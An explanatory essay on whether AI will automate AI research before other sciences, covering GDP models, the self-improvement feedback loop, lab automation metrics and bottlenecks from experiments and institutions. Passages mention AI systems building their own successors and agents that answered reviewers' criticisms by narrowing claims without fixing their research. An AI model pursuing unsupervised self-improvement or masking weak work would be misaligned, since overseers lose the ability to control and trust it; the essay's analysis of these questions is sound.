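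AI companies might also have reasons to automate some kinds of research early. The first capable agents may be expensive to run, so they would make most sense as substitutes for highly paid people, and AI researchers are among the best paid. Science can also tolerate failures, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. An agent that was occasionally brilliant but often wrong could therefore help a research group, though not a surgeon. In addition, few laws require a human to do research. These reasons apply most strongly to AI research, which could speed up its own automation, though Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit this.

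### What automating ordinary work would add

If AI spreads through the whole economy, the gains depend on how many tasks it can help with. In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in O*NET and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely, with only a computer and an internet connection. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. As with research, AI could therefore change many jobs while taking over few of them completely.

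Epoch AI uses the 34% figure in a task-based model, which treats the economy as a fixed collection of tasks and asks what happens to GDP when AI raises output in some of them:

| Effect of AI | Share of all tasks affected | Increase in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles output in a tenth of remote tasks | 3.4% | 1–2% |
| Raises output by 10% in half of remote tasks | 17% | About 1% |
| Doubles output in half of remote tasks | 17% | 6–10% |

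Doubling output in 17% of tasks adds much less than 17% to GDP, partly because output also depends on buildings, machines and other capital, which the extra work does not increase. Tasks also depend on one another. A software company that doubles its engineering without increasing its sales effort will probably not double its revenue, because sales become the bottleneck.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI multiplies output by *k* in a share *f* of tasks. The total amount of effective labour then grows by the factor

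*L* = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ

If tasks are perfect substitutes, *ρ* is 1 and doubling output in 17% of tasks raises effective labour by 17%. If σ is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*), which also gives the speed-up of a research project when AI accelerates some of its steps. The same doubling then raises effective labour by only 9%. With a labour elasticity of 0.6 and no extra capital, GDP rises by 9.9% in the first case and 5.5% in the second, and these figures are close to Epoch AI's range. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited output in those tasks would raise GDP by only about 12%.

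The value of σ matters much more when AI automates all remote work. Barnett considers a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the number of remote workers, nearly all of them digital, and assumes that half the people they displace move into other jobs. At σ = 0.5, US GDP would roughly double. Unlimited remote work alone would raise GDP by only half, because the other 66% of tasks would limit output. Displaced workers moving into those tasks would account for most of the remaining increase. At σ = 10, GDP would grow more than tenfold. Barnett thinks this scenario is more likely.

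Both patterns have occurred before. As farming became more mechanised, it shrank to 1–2% of the US economy, because people wanted only so much more food. Textiles took up a larger share of the British economy when machines made them cheaper. Barnett's main evidence that remote work would be like textiles comes from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers began to work from home and GDP fell by about 9%, less than many economists had expected. But he acknowledges that many of these people may have been doing work that never needed an office. In that case, the pandemic would show that remote tasks are common but provide little evidence on whether they can replace physical ones. His other evidence, studies of how well skilled and unskilled workers substitute for each other, mostly gives values between 1 and 3, well short of 10.

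Epoch AI's model gives no dates. Korinek and colleagues use a more detailed one to work out what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. They set σ at 0.5 and describe three scenarios, without saying how likely each is:

| Scenario | Share of the economy's work done with AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 32% higher |

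Very little of this comes through research. In all three scenarios, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. AI makes the economy larger, so a constant share of it pays for more research, but new ideas accumulate slowly. A 5% increase in GDP would raise yearly growth in total factor productivity only from about 1.00% to 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. If the extra research continued at the same level, the increase would eventually reach about 10%, but this would take decades.

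This supports Erdil and Barnett on where the economic gains will come from by 2030, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that AI gives research no benefit beyond its effect on the whole economy, and that new ideas do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The delay is easier to defend, because a discovery has to spread before it changes productivity, and one made in 2029 would have little time to spread by 2030.

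### How people used AI in 2025 and 2026

Records of AI use show where automation is starting, but little about what it is worth. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that coding made up 36% of the use of the company's AI model, Claude, while educational tasks made up 12.4% and scientific tasks 7.2%, up from 6.3%. According to The Decoder, coding was still the largest use in February 2026, at 35%, but the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website in three months. Anthropic (2026) thinks this is because early users favoured a few valuable uses, such as coding, and later ones brought a wider range of tasks. Erdil and Barnett predicted roughly this spread to other tasks.

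Coding is hard to count as evidence for either side. Epoch AI notes that most of the programming AI automates is for commercial and hobby software, but some is research code, so the 7.2% probably understates how much scientists use Claude. AI companies also have a commercial reason to concentrate on coding, whether or not it helps science. According to Epoch AI, the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly half the pay.

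The same records give less support to the idea that AI will take over routine jobs before more demanding ones. Anthropic found that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than the average task in the economy. But Claude's users are not typical workers, and they may be handing over only part of a demanding job.

Delegation is more direct evidence of automation than use alone. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an August 2026 survey in which one in five US workers said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. But delegation can be widespread and still involve little work. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from an estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it on those tasks about 10% of the time. At those rates, people were doing about 1.4% of the economy's work with AI, about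 a third of what even the modest scenario assumes for 2030.

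## The view that AI research will be automated first

Some forecasters and the leaders of some AI companies expect AI to take over AI research well before it takes over other sciences. Their reason is that AI researchers spend most of their working day writing code, running it on a cluster of chips and interpreting the results, whereas medical scientists, one of Erdil and Barnett's main examples, spend part of theirs handling tissue and toxic materials. These forecasters and company leaders think the automated researchers would then build better AI, which would speed up everything else.

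The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and most of its remaining research later that year. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### Why AI research suits AI

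An experiment in AI research is a program, so an agent can write it, run it and read the results entirely on a computer. Small experiments finish within hours. Many goals in the field also have a score, such as how fast a model trains, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that improve it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including training small language models.

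AI companies also control the workplace where their own research is done. They already have the code, the results of past experiments and logs of what their agents did. Their engineers see the agents fail every day and can train the next model to do better. To automate research at a hospital, by contrast, a company would need the hospital's records and the cooperation of its doctors and regulators.

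Much of the work may also need less originality than outsiders think. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

Automating AI research would also bring benefits quickly. Companies improve their models by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, which reach the same result with less compute. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, points out in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that better training algorithms have contributed more than half as much to this improvement as the growth in compute. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, while a new data centre can take years to build.

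### The feedback loop

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems suddenly starting to improve extremely fast, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Economists and forecasters often express this condition with a single number, *r*.

Let *S* stand for software efficiency, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. If *S* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let *I* stand for all the research that people and AI systems have done so far. Then *r* is the number of times that *S* doubles when *I* doubles. With both quantities set to 1 at the start,

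*S* = *I*^*r*

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Whenever *S* doubles, the company does research twice as fast. At *r* = 1, the next doubling of *S* needs twice as much research as the last one did, so it takes exactly as long. For other values of *r*, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes a year, which is an arbitrary choice, the results are as follows:

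| *r* | Length of the first three doublings, in months | Growth in software efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 6-fold |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 14-fold |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 32-fold |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | About 180-fold |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | Infinite after 41 months |

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so at *r* = 2 something outside the formula would have to stop the growth. One possibility is that *r* itself falls as researchers use up the easier improvements. Nobody knows what *r* is for the most advanced AI. Estimates for older kinds of software, such as chess engines and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1 and have wide margins of error. An *r* slightly below 1 would still allow a lot of progress. At *r* = 0.8, efficiency grows 14-fold in five years, and a real company would also be buying more chips.

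The loop also requires nearly all of the work to be automated, because any work left to people limits how fast research can go. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.

Chips are another limit, because AI researchers need them for experiments. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies their output by only 2^*a*, with *a* below 1, because they share the same chips. The doublings then get shorter only if *a* × *r* is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.6, an *r* of 1.25 is no longer enough, since the product is 0.75. More efficient software partly offsets this by letting researchers run more small experiments on the same chips. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full size can take up much of a company's compute.

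*AI 2027* partly accounts for such limits. Its imaginary company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system, but algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast. In real companies, it is hard to separate the contribution of agents from that of chips. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level in August 2026, and researchers who used coding agents more also ran more experiments, but the company's supply of compute had also grown greatly.

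### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Until June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours in total than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Agents can waste hours, so these figures don't show how much research they got done. OpenAI's researchers also now ask one another for technical help less often, which is a more telling sign. Attendance has fallen at several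 teams' sessions for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. They also needed help with longer tasks. Over six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

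Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research that AI performs, which it began reporting in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month. It rates each kind of work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

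By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. The increase is large enough that some error in the ratings would hardly matter. However, if the shares correspond to working time, doing Claude's 26% instantly and without supervision would by itself make the research only about 1.35 times as fast.

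### How much faster research has become

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Part of the work has also shifted to review, and engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

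In March, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest Claude model. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In its August 2026 risk report, the company gave a much smaller figure for its research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's position is that AI has made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

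These estimates can be consistent with each other. If AI makes part of the work four times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes twice as fast only if that part originally took two-thirds of the time. Researchers may also be spending some of the time they save on projects they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude fixed more than 800 problems that caused errors for Anthropic's customers. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, which nobody would have spent on them.

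Few people outside the companies can check these estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

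METR later had much closer access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. Even with this access, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations.

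### Engineering and judgement

Agents have improved fastest at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. They are still useful for comparing models, because every model started with the same code.

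Claude can also choose its own experiments when the goal is clear. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

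Kirgis and colleagues tested how an AI agent does research without a score to aim at. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the agent the central question of each paper, without the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike what it was designed for. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

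Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

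Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and noticed many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised most. The agents needed to change the research in response, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

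Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it, and the same problems appeared, so the fault is less likely to lie in one model or its tools. Before the tests, they had asked 12 collaborators to predict the results. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

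The results fit together if agents are good at searching for a better score but poor at deciding what would count as a good answer. How much this slows AI research depends on how often progress requires such decisions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much the leading companies depend on open-ended research. Anthropic expects large gains even if Claude never develops good judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude did everything else. This seems right for the next few years, but it supports predictions of AI research assistants more than predictions of a research loop that runs without people.

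Anthropic also suggests that AI systems may acquire "research taste" after lacking it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes. Its main evidence comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when a person took a detour. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

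This is real improvement on an important task, but the researchers in these cases had all made a poor choice. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor.

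### Would the skill carry over to other sciences?

A system that is excellent at AI research may be no good at biology. It will have practised on problems where it can run an experiment and see the result the same day. Biologists learn partly by watching cultures fail, and much of what they learn never appears in a paper. An AI system without that practice might design experiments that look sensible but don't work. On this view, AI companies could automate their own research completely and still have to train their systems separately in each new field.

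Anthropic expects systems that can do AI research on their own to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Some surely would transfer, such as planning a comparison, analysing data or finding a mistake in an argument. There is less reason to expect much more than that, because skill in one kind of computer work has so far not reliably brought skill in another. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were strong programmers, but they were not good researchers even within machine learning. METR's time horizons are also far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for writing code.

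A better reply is that automated AI researchers could reduce how much practice AI systems need. People learn a new laboratory technique from far fewer examples than a language model would require, so more efficient learning is possible. If AI researchers found out how to achieve it, a few months in a laboratory might replace the years of data a company would need now. AI companies could also pay for practice directly, by hiring specialists or running their own laboratories. Either way, the systems would have to wait for experiments to finish, and the first approach depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

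Clark himself thinks skill is not the only difficulty. He told Axios that today's institutions have very limited capacity to handle new drug candidates and would need much more to cope with a sudden abundance of them.

### When it might happen

OpenAI met its first target, an automated research intern by September 2026, which it had announced in the autumn of 2025. This gives some reason to take the March 2028 target seriously, though OpenAI both defined the intern and judged its own success. The next step also includes work that an intern can leave to others, such as choosing the question and noticing a dead end. The agents in the NeurIPS tests failed mainly at such things.

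Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete suggest a similar date. Anthropic expects that, if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI systems could complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. But the two NeurIPS questions had taken their authors months and, unlike most of METR's tasks, had no clear test of success. A system could therefore reach a horizon of several weeks and still be unable to run a research project. Anthropic considers it likely that AI will do most of its development work while people continue to set the direction. It thinks AI systems could also build their own successors, but is less certain of this.

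Companies may also decide to go more slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

Restricting a single model may do little to slow research as a whole. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one type of training for models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of that decline by using the chips for other models.

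## The view that experiments and institutions set the pace

If AI companies automate their own research, scientists in other fields may get better AI sooner, but biologists will still have to wait for cells to grow. Some people expect AI to change science slowly even if it becomes far more capable, because they think experiments, data, reviewers and regulators will hold science back.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, such as language models, building products with those methods, and people's decisions to use the products. Sudden progress in methods need not speed up the other two. In *A guide to understanding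 AI as normal technology*, they say this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems.

### How slow steps hold back fast ones

Suppose that desk research takes up half of a project and experiments take up the other half. If AI makes the desk research ten times as fast, the project needs 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. No improvement at the desk can make it more than twice as fast. The limit depends heavily on how much of the project is desk research:

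| Desk research as a share of the project | Desk work twice as fast | Desk work ten times as fast | Desk work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the 50% case, going from a tenfold speed-up to an instant answer shortens the total time by only another 9%. A much better AI would therefore add little unless it also reduced the time spent on experiments.

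Economists include this idea in their models of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table's columns and rows vary the first two. The bottlenecks are held fixed because a team must complete every step and cannot make up for a missing experiment with more analysis.

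In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the slow steps "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these links, so the large gains come late. Suppose AI makes another tenth of a project instant every year. After five years the project runs twice as fast, and after nine it runs ten times as fast. Someone who measured only the first five years might wrongly expect the gains to stay modest.

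In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti compare machines and people on individual tasks in the US economy. In the past, the productivity of machines and other capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that rate, machines take about 23 years to double their productivity relative to people. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, but the tasks left to people then limit overall growth. The paper's numbers are preliminary.

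### Waiting for experiments and data

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, is far more optimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor but describes the physical limits similarly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Many experiments must also run in sequence because each builds on the last. Better drug design may not remove these delays. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time however good the drug is.

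Sometimes scientists lack data rather than time. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists have plenty of data, but much of it is noisy. For example, a measurement of the proteins in a sample may not show which kind of cell they came from.

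Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety limits how fast an AI system can learn from the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because companies could not safely expand testing much from one round to the next. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will probably not allow such experiments to increase rapidly.

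AlphaFold's free predictions relieved a shortage of data on protein structures, so they offer a good test of these arguments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that scientists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use the predictions to help with these experiments. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15–40% relative to research on other proteins, but Hill and Stein find no evidence so far that early drug development has also increased.

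### More papers and the same number of readers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), go further and argue that AI could slow scientific progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, and the seven largest funders quadrupled their spending on research and development between 2000 and 2021, but by several measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only half had. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every such measure has flaws. One, which uses citations to identify papers that disrupt their field, does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

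They think progress has slowed because scientists can read only so many papers. In a crowded field, readers fall back on famous work, so authors take a risk by departing from it. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often. If this explanation is right, AI will slow progress further by helping everyone write more papers.

Another explanation is that scientists have already made the easier discoveries, and each new one takes more work. In that case AI should help, because it can supply the extra work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains little, since new tools and new fields keep bringing easy problems within reach. But they say researchers are far from agreeing on the cause. Their prediction that AI will slow science down is therefore much less certain than the claim that doubling the number of papers will not double progress.

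Scientific errors were already poorly policed before language models arrived. Peer reviewers, the scientists who assess a paper before a journal publishes it, do not normally examine its code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, but for 93% of the papers they had not done so. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that errors in using traditional machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Such errors can take years to surface, so other scientists may build on them in the meantime.

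By 2026, AI was adding to reviewers' work. According to *AI in scientific publishing*, a July 2026 article in *Science*, publishers need more human effort to check AI-generated papers rigorously, which makes publishing slower and more expensive.

Reviewers could in principle keep up. If researchers spend 5% of their time on peer review and AI doubles the number of papers, they would need another 5%, or two hours of a 40-hour week. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saved them nearly seven hours. Incentives are the harder problem, because careers depend much more on publishing papers than on reviewing them, so scientists have little reason to spend the saved time on reviewing.

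AI could do some of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to find flaws in published papers. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers were fairly good at finding flaws, but the agents mostly failed to fix them.

### What 41 million papers show

The largest study of AI's effect on science as a whole is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI, and it found 310,957, or 0.75%. Its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts, with an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 (the score penalises both false alarms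 and missed papers).

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely samples of papers spread, and found that the AI papers spread 4.63% less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists use AI most where data is plentiful.

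The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, not science at different times, so it does not show that science has narrowed, although people often describe it that way. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could cover somewhat less ground without noticeably changing the range of science. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to work on the ones that suit AI, which could happen given how much AI users gain.

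The career figures have a similar problem, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to use AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. Most of their data also predates language models. The most common methods in it include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades old. Their results for the period since 2023 are preliminary, and their method misses scientists who use a chatbot without mentioning it.

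Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold instead drew basic research towards less-studied proteins. The two findings are compatible if the availability of data determines where scientists use AI. A tool that needs a lot of data attracts them to well-studied subjects, while one that supplies missing data can make neglected subjects easier to study.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements very well, and they corrected errors by adding more small circles to the orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a recent experiment in which an AI model learned from 10 million planetary orbits and predicted new ones well, but did not discover the law of gravity behind them. This problem matters less in weather forecasting, where the goal is a good prediction,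 than in sciences where researchers want an explanation.

### Rules and habits

People also need time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Laboratories may have to make similar changes, for instance if AI starts to suggest more experiments than their staff can run.

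In high-stakes work, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

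This argument fits hospitals better than desk research, where scientists have taken up AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that adoption in science is now well ahead of quality control. A scientist who publishes a flawed analysis often faces no consequences for years, whereas a company that sells a shoddy AI product may lose customers. Science could therefore suffer from adopting AI too fast in desk research while hospitals and regulators are still adopting it slowly.

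### The case for tenfold progress in biology

Amodei agrees that intelligence has diminishing returns, but he thinks the returns remain large. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Besides analysing data, these systems would choose experiments, invent new methods and direct laboratory robots or human staff. Amodei guesses that biology could then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

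He bases this on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

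These arguments are reasonable but weaker than they look. A researcher who makes one great discovery attracts more money and better students, which makes a second one easier. CRISPR's promise is easy to see in hindsight, but people forget the ideas that looked just as good and failed. Amodei also says that major discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, often waited years because other scientists did not support them, and it is not obvious that more intelligence would fix that.

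For a project that is half desk research to go ten times faster, its experiments would have to take a fifth as long as before, even if the desk work became instant. AI might achieve some of this by choosing experiments better. If a team needs five rounds of experiments at two months each, and AI helps it find the answer in two rounds, the experiments take four months instead of ten. Over time, AI might also develop tests on cells that replace slower tests on animals.

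Running ten times as many projects in parallel could let a field make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project took as long as it does now. Amodei thinks most major discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once. However, these projects would need roughly ten times as many experiments, and the equipment and people or robots to run them. Amodei is much more doubtful about a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to happen in sequence, and animal studies and new instruments would have to work the first time.

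Some readers find even this too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way around most of these bottlenecks. That is true over a long enough period, but it is no reason to expect solutions by 2030.

### What could be settled by 2030

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, which he wrote in 2024 could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. By his definition, such AI can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. In 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed help with tasks of a few hours, which suggests the period had not yet begun. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2028, the period would end between 2033 and 2038. Amodei expects slow experiments and human institutions to limit AI heavily at first, and expects AI to find ways around them later.

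The two sides therefore disagree less about laboratories in 2030 than their essays suggest. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related objection that it is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while leaders of AI companies are talking about very different future systems.

By 2030, researchers should be able to tell whether the time scientists save on desk work leads to more finished projects, whether peer review has kept up, and whether scientists who use AI are drawing research away from subjects with little data. It will probably take longer to find out whether AI can replace most animal experiments or make biology as a whole ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades and say they do not know what will come after that.

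## Software: does faster coding speed up research?

Most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are minor in software. A program runs in seconds or hours, and a programmer who doesn't like the result can delete it and try again. If AI speeds up any research soon, it should speed up software research. Based on 2025 trends, Epoch AI expected AI systems to solve SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027. By 2030, it expected them to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description.

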